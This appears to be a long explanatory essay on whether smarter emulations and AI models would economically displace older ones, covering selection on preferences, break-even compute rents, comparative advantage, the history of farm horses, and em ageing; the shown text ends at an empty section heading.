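# Would Smarter Minds Displace Older Ones? Selection on Intelligence and on Preferences among Emulations and AIs

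## What displacement and selection mean for minds that can be copied

A whole brain emulation, or em, is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Nobody has built one yet. Engineers make AI models, the systems that now write code and answer questions, by training them on data rather than by reproducing a particular person's brain. Unlike a person, an em or an AI model is a file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run a second copy or a million, and every copy starts with all the skills of the original.

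Would a smarter mind of this sort push out the less capable ones that came before it? If everyone could then copy the smartest mind, ability would no longer set minds apart. Would small differences in what minds want, such as whether they save or spend and how readily they copy themselves, then determine which minds multiply?

These questions are more than thirty years old. The economist Robin Hanson raised them for emulations in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about the evolutionary side in 2004. Carl Shulman considered emulations and AI together in a 2010 seminar talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the evolutionary argument to AI systems.

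Hanson, who calls ems "uploads", describes copying one by reading out the state of its brain model and writing it into new hardware while the original keeps running. The two minds are identical at first and diverge as their experiences differ. The copy needs no upbringing or professional training, so the number of ems could grow as fast as factories make hardware, provided somebody pays for it. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training, and every running instance uses the same weights. A lineage is all the copies, modified or not, that descend from one original mind or model.

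### Losing work, losing share, ceasing to exist

Displacement can mean that a mind loses its work, loses its share of resources, or stops existing. One of these losses can easily happen without the others, and Hanson's essay contains a case of each.

Hanson imagines an em contract lawyer who agrees to further copies of herself as long as each copy can earn a living. Wages in the trade fall to about the least she will accept, and many earlier contract lawyers lose their jobs, even though there are now more contract lawyers than before. Losing work need not ruin anyone. A person who owned shares in the firms that lend to ems could stop working and still get richer. But if that person's family declines to copy itself, it becomes an ever smaller part of the population and of total wealth, what Hanson calls "a rich but marginalized lineage." Displacement can also threaten a copy's existence. Hanson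 considers a copy made for a risky venture. If the venture fails and the money runs out, the copy's creditors or landlords evict it from its hardware.

A lineage can lose share of the population while it grows. If its number of copies grows 3% a year and the whole population grows 10%, then after twenty years it has 1.8 times as many copies but about 27% of its original share.

AI models can already lose their jobs without ceasing to exist. The developer Anthropic retires older models, which normally means withdrawing them from public use, to free capacity for new releases, according to its *Model deprecations*. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) acknowledges that replacing a model has drawbacks even when the new one is clearly better, and the company has committed to keeping the weights of retired models. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, according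 to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, but paying customers could still use the model afterwards, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reported.

When a model's weights are stored on a disk and no instance is running, the model does nothing but has not been erased. This condition has no good human parallel. Storing the weights costs much less than running the model, so competition for compute (the hardware and energy on which a digital mind runs) affects whether a mind runs much more than whether its file survives.

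### What selection requires

A buyer who swaps an old model for a better one displaces the old one in a single step. Selection takes longer. It is a change in a population's make-up that happens because some heritable variants spread more than others. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced it to three principles: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary, though he offers new wordings.

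Lewontin deliberately left scarcity and any particular mechanism of inheritance off the list. Traits can be inherited through genes or culture, and two strains of bacteria in a broth with more food than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin's simplest example has no organisms. Experimenters let RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube, and in the presence of an inhibiting chemical the ordinary type took 4.1 minutes to double while a mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present.

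Software can meet all of these conditions. Ems would vary because the people they were copied from vary, and copies of one person would add to the variety as they diverged. AI models vary too. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and adapt one another's. One IBM model had 146 documented derivatives, in a family tree five generations deep. Models from the same family resembled each other far more than random pairs did, which suggests heredity as well. But the comparison used the labels that developers attach to models (licence, language, task), so it is weak evidence about behaviour.

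Differential propagation is the easiest condition to meet, since some models run on many machines and others on none. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) defines an AI program's fitness as the computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants. For ems, the equivalent would be the new hardware that wages and loans can buy.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, deliberately combined the conditions. Their populations consisted of twenty language-model agents that differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. The experimenters removed agents that went bankrupt and replaced them with agents whose prompts were altered copies of successful agents' prompts. The populations evolved even though only the prompt passed from parent to child.

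### How well copies keep preferences

The second opening question depends on whether preferences, as well as skills, pass from one generation of minds to the next. An exact copy inherits all of the original's preferences. Hanson emphasized that this sets copied ems apart from human children, who take up many values from people other than their parents. Inheritance is less certain when somebody alters the copy or trains a new model on the old one's output.

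In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the second case. They trained a small language model to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained words, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy produced the numbers used to train the next fresh copy, and the process continued for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals. Its immediate successor did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, although no model after the first had seen a word about owls in this training. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. So the preference survived being passed on through numbers alone, but after the first big drop it lost about a tenth of its strength per generation. These figures come from three chains, two of which the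 experimenters picked because an unusually large part of their output passed the filter, so other chains might preserve the preference less well.

Political leanings spread in a similar way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that models with a trained-in leaning passed it to smaller "student" models through training material that contained no opinion questions. They also tried to train such leanings out of eleven versions of one model, which ranged from always siding with the typical Republican answer to almost always siding with the Democratic one. Training them to imitate a roughly even mix of answers brought every version back to the middle. Training on a balanced mix of paired preferred and rejected answers left them close to where they started. *Reward models*, which score other models' answers during training, also keep earlier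 leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that those built on Meta's Llama lean toward agency (roughly, getting ahead) and those built on Google's Gemma lean toward communion (roughly, getting along), and traced these leanings to the base models.

AIs do inherit preferences, but imperfectly, and how faithfully depends on the training method. Ems copied without alteration would inherit preferences more faithfully.

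### How a small advantage adds up

In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) calculates a type's next share of the population by multiplying its present share by its fitness (how many descendants it leaves) and dividing by the population's average fitness. The average cancels when we divide one lineage's share by another's, so each period multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of their fitnesses. On a logarithmic scale, this multiplication becomes addition. If one lineage grows faster than the other by s per period, the log-odds of its share (the natural logarithm of the ratio of its share to the rest) therefore rise by s every period.

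Going from 1% to 99% raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 99 to 1, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so the rise takes about 9.2/s periods.

| Growth advantage s per period | Periods from 1% to 99% | If a period is one day | If a period is a 25-year human generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9,190 | 25 years | 230,000 years |
| 0.01 | 919 | 2.5 years | 23,000 years |
| 0.1 | 92 | 3 months | 2,300 years |

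The last two columns show why copying matters so much to the argument. The arithmetic is the same for people and software, and only the length of the period differs. Starting from a very rare variant does not add much time. At s = 0.01, a lineage that starts as one in a million needs about 922 periods to reach 1% of the population. When the advantage is large, displacement is almost immediate. In Lewontin's example of evening primrose pollen, one gene outcompetes its rival 2.7 to 1, and the rival's frequency drops tenfold in 2.3 generations.

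All this assumes that s is constant, but in a market it may well change. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) describes models in which prices move as capital shifts between firms, which changes how firms rank by profit and can let inefficient firms drive out efficient ones. A lineage of em lawyers would face the same problem, since each additional copy lowers the wage that made copying worthwhile.

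Instances of one AI lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit them all at once (*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, 2026). When risk is shared this way, a lineage's long-run success depends on the average *logarithm* of its growth factor rather than the average growth factor itself. Suppose a lineage is equally likely to triple or shrink to a fifth of its size in each period. Its average growth factor is 1.6, but one good and one bad period together multiply its size by 0.6. In the long run it dwindles to nothing, while a lineage growing a steady 1% per period takes over.

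### The Price equation and correlated traits

The Price equation, after the population geneticist George Price, says how selection moves the average of any trait. In its simplest form it reads:

change in mean trait = Cov(fitness, trait) / mean fitness

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose half of a population of ems save 10% of their income and leave 1.0 copies each per period, while the other half save 30% and leave 1.2. The covariance between saving and copies is one percentage point and mean fitness is 1.1, so the average saving rate rises from 20% to about 20.9% in one period. If everyone instead saves 20%, the covariance is zero whatever saving does for growth. The average then stays at 20%, because selection cannot act on a trait that does not vary. Blume and Easley make the same point about firms, arguing that if no firm maximizes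 profits, competition cannot select one that does.

If everyone runs minds of equal ability, ability drops out of the covariance, and selection acts on whatever other traits still vary and affect growth. But if everyone runs copies of the same mind, preferences don't vary either, at least until the copies diverge or somebody modifies them. Selection therefore shifts from ability to preferences only if there are several lineages of about equal ability that want different things, or if copies' preferences diverge faster than their skills.

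The short equation holds only when descendants match their parents exactly. Frank gives the full version, which adds a second term for changes in transmission. The owl preference shows how large this term can be. If a preference loses a tenth of its strength each generation, selection would have to add back a tenth of its average value each time to hold it steady. Changes in transmission can also push a whole population in one direction even without competition. Laufer and colleagues found that models adapted from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent, the reverse of what random mutation would produce. Developers were independently making similar changes, such as dropping other languages in favour of English. Harris expects AIs that design their own successors to make even larger directed changes, and shows that average fitness then need not rise.

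Some critics call the equation an empty tautology. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity, but defends it as a way of separating the effect of selection from everything else. The equation cannot forecast many rounds ahead unless someone supplies the fitnesses.

Selection on one trait can also change another trait that is correlated with it. If farmers breed only from their heaviest hens, the eggs will get larger over the generations, even though the farmers aren't selecting for egg size, because some of the same genes affect both. Biologists call these correlated traits. The correlation exists before any selection takes place. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, agents that wrote out more of their working got more sums right, with a correlation of about 0.8. The correlation was nearly as strong in a comparison population where the experimenters removed agents at random. A preference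 could spread among minds in the same way, by being correlated with a trait that selection favors.

### Whose preferences, and whose motives

"Selection on preferences" can refer to the preferences of those who buy or breed minds, or to the preferences of the minds themselves. A dog breeder who likes floppy ears breeds the dogs that have them, while a dog's liking for company is a trait its puppies may inherit. In the Price equation, the first kind of preference helps to set fitness, and the second kind is the trait.

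For present AI models, selection by buyers is the obvious kind. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that users' demands define the selective pressure on AI, and that AI systems have "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values. By contrast, if an em earned wages and paid for its own copies, its taste for saving would affect how many descendants it could afford, whether or not any customer knew or cared. The two kinds of selection can mix in practice. Hanson expects investors to seek out ems with unusually pliable values, since these are the most likely to repay their loans. In that case lenders would choose ems for their own reasons, and the chosen ems' values would spread.

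A market can also favour a trait that nobody chose. The economist Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. Firms likewise survive by making a profit and doing better than their actual competitors, whether through reasoning or luck. In this analogy with biological evolution, imitation corresponds to heredity and innovation to mutation.

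Alchian was wary of treating survival as evidence of merit. If a million pairs of Parisians tossed coins all day, and each pair stopped once its players were tied again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Pilgrim and colleagues found that chance also eliminated lineages in their comparison population, where on average only 6.7 of the twenty founding lineages were left after 25 rounds of random removals. The rise of one lineage is therefore poor evidence of selection until someone has worked out what chance alone would produce.

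When selection operates through a market, it acts on results. Two ems who work the same hours at the same quality and spend their wages alike will leave the same number of copies, even if one is motivated by love of the work and the other by fear of deletion.

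## When a more productive mind makes an older one too costly to run

A mind that has to support itself needs, above all, to earn as much from its work as its upkeep costs. Emulations are the clearest case, because they could sell their own labour and rent hardware.

### How copying brings wages down to upkeep

Suppose the first em lawyer drafts one contract an hour for $50 and rents her hardware for $5 an hour. (All the dollar figures for em lawyers here are invented.) A copy of her could expect the same surplus of $45 an hour, so lenders would finance one. Hanson points out that the copy needs no starting wealth. She can begin life in debt for her hardware and still find life worth living if she expects her wages to cover the repayments and a bearable standard of living.

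Every new copy of the lawyer drafts more contracts, which lowers the fee, and occupies more hardware, which raises the rent. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that in a perfectly competitive market copying would continue until the fee equaled the rent. If both were $12 an hour, each lawyer would earn only what it cost to run her, and nobody would gain by making another. Economists call such a wage Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that human populations grow until wages barely keep people alive.

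Copying might stop before wages fall to subsistence. Hanson defines the subsistence limit as the point where any lower standard of living would cut an em's productivity so much that she could not afford even that lower standard. He contrasts this with a values limit, where hardly any capable em thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage. He doubts that the values limit would hold for long, because a few ems willing to work for less can set the wage for a whole trade, as long as there are enough of them that they can't collude to keep it up.

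On a mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney objected that an em who copies herself harms other ems by lowering their wages. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Upload Economics*, replied that a better product always hurts competitors, but that in a competitive market this causes no net loss because buyers gain what sellers lose. He added that some redistribution would leave every creature better off. This is a standard result about total gains and losses, but it does little to help a lawyer who can no longer pay for her hardware unless someone carries out the redistribution.

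### The break-even condition

Let *q* be the work a mind does in an hour, *h* the compute it uses, *p* the price of a unit of work and *r* the hourly rent for a unit of compute. The mind can live on its wages only if

p·q ≥ r·h

or, after dividing both sides by p·h,

q/h ≥ r/p

The left side is the mind's productivity per unit of compute. The right side contains only market prices, which are the same for everybody. Free copying raises r/p until it equals the q/h of the best mind available. That mind then just breaks even, and any mind with a lower q/h runs at a loss. Speed alone makes no difference, because an em who works twice as fast on twice the hardware earns double but also pays double for hardware. Hanson therefore notes that he means wages per product, not per hour.

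Suppose a newcomer enters the market where lawyers earn $12 an hour and pay $12 in rent, and she drafts 10% more contracts on the same hardware. She earns $13.20 an hour and keeps $1.20 after rent, so lenders finance copies of her until that surplus is gone. If only the rent changes, it rises to $13.20 while the older lawyer still earns $12. If only the fee changes, the older lawyer's earnings fall to $10.91 while the rent stays at $12. Either way, she now earns about 91% of her upkeep. Shulman concludes that when competition is this intense, even a modest productivity advantage would let a new lineage outbid the others for hardware and price them out of existence, if they live on wages alone.

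Suppose instead that the newcomer drafts 30% more contracts but needs 50% more compute. She takes in $15.60 and owes $18, so she earns only 87% of her upkeep. Nobody finances copies of her, and the older lawyers keep their jobs.

This second newcomer may well be the more intelligent lawyer, but greater intelligence helps a mind compete only if it raises the value of its work proportionally more than it raises its hardware costs. A less intelligent mind can even have the advantage. A stripped-down em who drafts 0.8 contracts an hour on half the hardware gets 1.6 contracts out of each unit of compute, and would displace both the original lawyer and the newcomer who was 10% better. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, an essay on human workers, similarly predicts that firms will use whatever combination of inputs delivers the most output per dollar.

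The comparison above doesn't apply to a kind of contract that only the cleverer mind can draft, however many ordinary lawyers work on it, because she is then selling a different product at a different price. Small differences in productivity also matter only near break-even. When lawyers still earned $50 and paid $5, even an em who was half as productive as the best could live comfortably. She struggles to cover her costs only after copying has used up the surplus.

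### Comparative advantage and the rent

Economists have a well-known reason to doubt that a better worker must put a worse one out of work. Even someone who is worse at everything has a comparative advantage in some task, meaning they give up less other work to do it than anyone else would. The economics writer Noah Smith applied this to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026). In his example, a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. It still makes sense for the human to see the patient, because using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

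The argument looks different when both workers run on compute. Suppose an older and a newer mind each occupy one unit of it, and can do the following in an hour:

| | Translations | or contracts | Contracts given up per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older mind | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Newer mind | 6 | 12 | 2 |

The newer mind is better at both tasks, but the older one has a comparative advantage in translation. If the older mind spends an hour on four translations, it saves the newer mind 40 minutes, enough to draft eight contracts. If the older mind spent that hour drafting contracts instead, it would produce only two. Specialising therefore yields a gain from trade of six contracts for each hour the older mind works.

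But the older mind also has to pay rent on the unit of compute it occupies. That unit could run a second copy of the newer mind, which would draft twelve contracts an hour, so competing users will bid the rent up to the value of twelve contracts an hour. Even in its best job, translation, the older mind earns only the value of eight contracts an hour, which covers two-thirds of its rent.

The same calculation works for any number of tasks. If anyone can copy the newer mind and it works in every trade, its break-even condition fixes the price of every kind of work. The older mind then does best in the trade where its productivity per unit of compute is highest relative to the newer mind's, which here is translation, at 4/6. It covers its upkeep only if it is at least as productive as the newer mind, per unit of compute, in at least one trade, so a comparative advantage is no longer enough.

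Smith recognises that the protection depends on a constraint specific to the stronger producer. Compute is such a constraint when the weaker producer is a human, because human brains don't use any. But if his human doctor were an older em who needed the same compute as the AI, she would bring in $200 an hour on hardware that could bring in $2,000. Energy isn't specific to AI, because humans need it too, and Smith accepts that AI's owners might bid its price so high that people couldn't afford food. He thinks the cost of building chip factories will probably hold AI back before energy does, but in the 2026 version of the essay he recommends laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need.

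His critics go further. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a 2024 reply, argues that the principle rests on simplifying assumptions that fail once AI is strong enough. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular threshold. This shows that human wages could fall below subsistence. But an older mind on rented, general-purpose hardware must earn less than it costs to run whenever a newer mind beats it at everything and anyone can copy the newer one.

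### Old machines and farm horses

Factories often run old machines next to better new ones. The owner has already paid for the old machine and can't get the money back by switching it off, so it is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. A buyer of a new machine also has to recover the purchase price. If the old machine costs $8 an hour to run, and a new one costs $5 an hour plus $4 for its share of the purchase price, the owner will keep the old machine but wouldn't buy another like it. The owner will scrap it once new machines cost less than $8 an hour in total. Economists study this as vintage capital.

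*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001) found that American farm horses were replaced in much this way. Farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million by 1960. Tractors lowered the price of a grown horse relative to the cost of raising one, and breeders responded quickly. A permanent 10% drop in that ratio reduced the proportion of colts by roughly 7 to 9%. By about 1930 breeders were producing only half the colts needed to maintain the herd. The horses already on the farms kept working, and their average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. From the mid-1920s, except in the worst of the Depression, horses accounted for only 15 to 30% of investment in new farm power, but in 1930 they still supplied 60% of the power farms had.

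Falling prices also partly protected horses. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but the price of a horse had already halved in five years, partly because northern farms and cities were getting rid of theirs. Cheap horses helped to delay the switch to tractors in the South.

A digital mind would get much less of this protection. The sunk cost is mostly in the hardware, and its owner can load a better mind onto it within minutes. An older em could therefore be replaced immediately, whereas a horse could keep working into old age. She would be safer on a machine with too little memory to run the better mind. Without competition from better minds, the machine's rent would fall towards the price of its electricity.

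An experienced em's training is also a sunk cost, while the newcomers it competes with still have to learn the job. Hanson expects most of that learning to come from watching and working with colleagues. But copies inherit skills, so a newcomer's lineage has to pay for the training only once.

Horses had survived earlier machines well. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one was left by 1833, after the railway opened. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because horses were needed to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations. The railway replaced horses at one task but created work for them at others, whereas the internal combustion engine, once engineers had improved it enough, replaced them at nearly all of their tasks.

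The essay also uses the example of a farm where a horse's day of ploughing frees a tractor to haul an extra 10 ton-miles of freight. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, but the farmer will keep it only if that freight brings in more than the horse costs to feed. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. Cheaper feed slowed the horses' decline but did not stop it.

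Older ems would be worse off than horses in this respect, because newer minds compete with them for compute, and each new copy raises the cost of running them. Tractors don't eat hay, so their spread made horses cheaper to keep. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the cropland used to feed horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960.

### What models of human wages imply

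Most economists who model human-level AI study what would happen to human workers. Their conclusions must be corrected before they apply to older digital minds, because digital minds, unlike people, have to rent compute to think.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing energy or food, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which doesn't have to. AI ends up doing all bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

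Human wages in the model stay above zero but settle at or below the value of the compute that AI would need to do the same work. If an AI needs 20 units of compute to replace an hour of a technician's work, and each unit could produce $3 of output elsewhere, an employer will pay the technician up to $60 an hour. People do best by specialising in whatever work would take AI the most compute. But wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income goes to zero as compute accumulates. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all of today's computers would be equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. He cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second.

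He also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they weren't, workers could form a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is scarce too, those workers would have to compete with the AI economy for it.

An older em cannot escape this way because her zone would need compute from the start. Restrepo's wage formula leads to the same conclusion. In the example where the newcomer is 10% more productive, the newcomer would need 0.91 units of compute to match the older lawyer's hourly output, so an hour of her work is worth 0.91 units. A human lawyer with the same output would keep all of that, but the em owes rent on a full unit, which is more than she earns.

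Forecasts of wages below *human* subsistence need a further assumption. Matthew Barnett made the case in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), using a standard production function in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land:

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

AI that can do any human job counts as extra labour, and investment can expand capital, but the amount of land is fixed. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *n*, the wage changes by a factor of n^(−c). With c = 0.1, a thousandfold increase halves the wage, unless technology (A) also doubles. Barnett expects technical progress to outweigh this effect for a while. But he argues that progress must eventually slow, since even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹. The wage could then fall to the running cost of an AI worker, which may well be less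 than the cost of feeding a person. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance that they will within a century.

The economist Philip Trammell worked out which assumptions the result depends on. His summary covers an economy with plentiful capital and no improvement in the technology that makes human labour more productive:

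| If all labour and capital double, output | Wages if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people | Wages if machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | could go either way | fall |
| doubles | rise | could go either way |
| more than doubles | rise | rise |

People often reason that nobody will hire them at a decent wage if a robot can do the job for the price of a little electricity. Trammell replies that if doubling labour and capital doubles output, the electricity becomes valuable, and its owners can grow rich without any worker losing pay. The common reasoning holds for the whole economy only if crowding makes each worker less productive, as in the top row. Trammell considers this effect weak at present because only a small share of income goes to natural resources.

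But Trammell also found that wages could fall even without crowding. If machines that need no people become much more productive, investors may move their money into them and out of the tools that people use. Barnett replied that he had set out almost exactly the same conditions himself. The two differ mainly in emphasis and in how likely they think those conditions are.

Trammell is more critical of Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's (2024) calculation that wages would stagnate at a low level once capital could fully replace labour. They fitted a production function to today's economy, then made capital and labour perfect substitutes while holding another parameter constant. Trammell points out that they had no particular reason to hold that parameter constant, and that a different choice can produce almost any wage, so theory alone gives little guidance on where human wages would settle.

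People with other income, like the shareholders in Hanson's essay, need not become poor when wages fall. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work*, a post on the blog of the AI company Mechanize, that most people would probably become much better off even if wages collapsed.

### When older minds keep their work

The case for displacement assumes that the newer mind can do everything the older one does. *What about the horses* argues that AI will not replace people as engines replaced horses, because AI is an imperfect substitute. A perfect substitute would replace the same number of people in every task, so an AI that can replace a thousand programmers but only two economists is an imperfect one. Readers of the essay objected that a new AI worker can be copied in perhaps twenty minutes, while a new human worker takes twenty years to produce.

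Being less outmatched at some tasks than at others doesn't guarantee that an older digital mind can support itself. In the translation example, the newer mind was six times as good at contracts but only one and a half times as good at translation, and the older mind still couldn't pay its rent. The older mind would be safer if customers regarded the two minds' work as different products, because its work would then become more valuable as it grew scarcer. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch from one product to the other.

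Suppose the newer mind is 10% more productive, and buyers would want equal amounts of both minds' work at equal prices. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, the older lineage breaks even again once it has shrunk to supplying about 83% as much work as the newer one. At an elasticity of 10 that share falls to 39%, and at 50 to less than 1%. *What about the horses* reports an elasticity of just under 2 between more and less skilled human workers. Two em lawyers drafting the same standard contracts would presumably be much closer substitutes than those workers are. Hanson expects variety to matter more in creative trades, where a large family of copies may suffer from thinking too much alike.

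Older minds can also survive by working alongside newer ones. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* describes a radiologist who explains results to patients and decides next steps with colleagues, while AI reads the scans. More scans mean more work for the radiologist. An older em who knew a client's affairs could similarly benefit from better colleagues, until one of them also learned the client's affairs.

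Limits on copying help older minds if they cap the number of copies. If the law allows only a thousand copies of the better lawyer and customers need more work than these can do, the fee has to stay high enough to keep some older lawyers in business, and the thousand earn more than their upkeep. A high licence fee gives less protection, because the owner of the better mind can price its work just below the older mind's break-even point and take all the customers. Hanson expects sellers of em labour to charge more than its running cost to recover the cost of training. Shulman adds that a superorganism, whose copies share the same aims, could restrain its own copying without courts to enforce the limit.

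Abundant compute would give older minds only limited protection. If hardware became plentiful faster than anyone wanted to copy the best mind, the rent would fall below what that mind could pay, and somewhat less productive minds could afford it too. A rent 30% below the best mind's break-even point would support minds up to 30% less productive. But as long as people keep making copies, they will use up the extra hardware. Smith and Restrepo draw different conclusions about wages, but they agree that compute would never become free, however abundant, because it would always have other valuable uses. In Restrepo's basic model, the price of a unit of compute settles at a constant while total output keeps growing. Running one older mind would then take a shrinking share of the economy's income, even if that mind's wages never covered the cost.

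## How older emulations lose work, and whether savings can keep them running

An em can lose her job even without competition from more intelligent minds. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) uses standard economics and social science to predict how a society of emulations would work. He argues that experience first makes a mind productive and later makes it inflexible, so within a few subjective centuries (centuries as the em experiences them), younger ems do the job better and she has to retire. Her replacement may well be a younger copy of herself.

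### Why experience eventually counts against an em

Hanson compares this to software rot. As programmers adapt a large program to new demands, it becomes fragile and harder to change, until writing a new one costs less than repairing it. Filiatrault interviewed him in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025) about why this happens to all large codebases. In a talk on the book, Hanson said that people similarly start out with fluid intelligence, the ability to learn and solve unfamiliar problems, and end up with crystallized intelligence, the knowledge they have built up. Moving an em to new hardware wouldn't help, because her file contains her habits as well as her skills.

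In another example with imaginary figures, one copy of the em lawyer is fifty subjective years older than another. Her experience lets the older copy draft 10% more contracts an hour. But the rules change once a year, and she needs twelve weeks to master the new ones, while the younger copy needs four. The older copy therefore does as much in her 40 productive weeks a year as the younger one would in 44, but the younger one has 48. Both use the same hardware, so the older copy is about 8% less productive per unit of compute, and she falls below break-even once copying has brought wages down to the cost of upkeep. If the rules changed only every second year, she would come out slightly ahead.

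A career's length therefore depends on how fast the work changes as well as on the brain. Hanson told the podcast Future Thinkers that he expects the em economy to double roughly every month and jobs to change about as quickly. An em running at a thousand times human speed experiences a century in about five weeks, so she can finish a career before her skills go out of date. A slower em would have to retrain partway through. His estimates of how long a mind stays useful range from about one subjective century in the talk to a few centuries in the book.

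Hanson puts the age of peak productivity at 50 or more for most ems, and says in the talk that for humans it is nearer 40 or 50. The peak varies with the job. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex quotes the book's figures for painters, who do their best work at about 46 to 52 if they work by experiment and 24 to 34 if they start from a concept. Hanson expects most working ems to be close to the best age for their job, because employers would train one em until she approached her peak and then copy her many times.

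An employer could also save a copy of a fifty-year-old em and restart her indefinitely, but her training would soon be out of date, so somebody has to keep training younger copies in newer methods. This works because different parts of a mind age differently. In his Overcoming Bias post *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson notes that what a brain learns over a lifetime seems to slowly rot, while the inherited machinery it learns with shows little sign of rot. A lineage can therefore renew itself from its young members, although each em ages.

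The evidence for this comes from ageing people and ageing programs, and nobody has observed a healthy brain with two centuries of experience. Human brain tissue also deteriorates with age, but an em's brain would not. If that deterioration causes most of the loss of flexibility in people, ems might stay employable for much longer than Hanson thinks.

According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, an em who can no longer earn her upkeep may choose to be erased, or someone else may erase her. If she has earnings or investments, she can retire and run very slowly, which is very cheap. She might also archive herself and have someone restart her now and then to see what has changed.

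### Whether anyone would make smarter ems

Hanson's working assumption is that an em is a black box, which its owner can copy, erase, and run fast or slowly, but cannot usefully edit beyond a limited set of tweaks. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) reports that Hanson allows for moderate enhancement, which at most doubles IQ before returns diminish, and gives reasons why this would change his analysis only slightly. He reportedly doubts that evolutionary methods would achieve much more, because random changes tend to harm a brain and nobody understands brains well enough to pick helpful ones.

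But ems would be unusually easy to experiment on. Alexander points out that researchers could run randomized trials on thousands of copies of one test subject and use a backup to restore any copy that died. They could also breed ems by making random changes to many copies, testing them at work, copying the best and repeating the process. At a thousand times human speed, a test lasting one subjective year would take less than nine hours.

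Whether breeding raises productivity depends largely on the average effect of random changes. If they leave productivity unchanged on average, with a standard deviation of 1%, the best of a thousand altered copies would be about 3% more productive than the original, and ten rounds of breeding would add more than a third in under four days. If they lower productivity by 5% on average, with the same standard deviation, the best of the thousand would be nearly 2% less productive than the original, so breeding would not raise productivity however fast each round was.

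Some people function well after surgeons remove half of their brain, which suggests that many changes to a brain would do little harm. But breeders need changes that help, and drugs offer better evidence that these exist. Alexander expects employers to give ems the equivalent of a stimulant such as Adderall, applied only to the parts of the brain where it improves concentration. Side effects on the body would not matter, and a backup could replace any mind that the treatment damaged. The treated em would be no more intelligent, but she would get more work done on the same hardware.

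Hanson reportedly wasn't very confident that nobody would breed ems for intelligence, but he was more confident that the results would not change em society dramatically. Even if he is right about society, the consequences for individual ems could be severe, because when wages barely cover upkeep, a 10% improvement is enough to put everyone without it out of work. An older em could keep working if she could adopt the improvement herself, but not if it worked only on young brains or had to be built in before training.

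### Why other software might replace ems slowly

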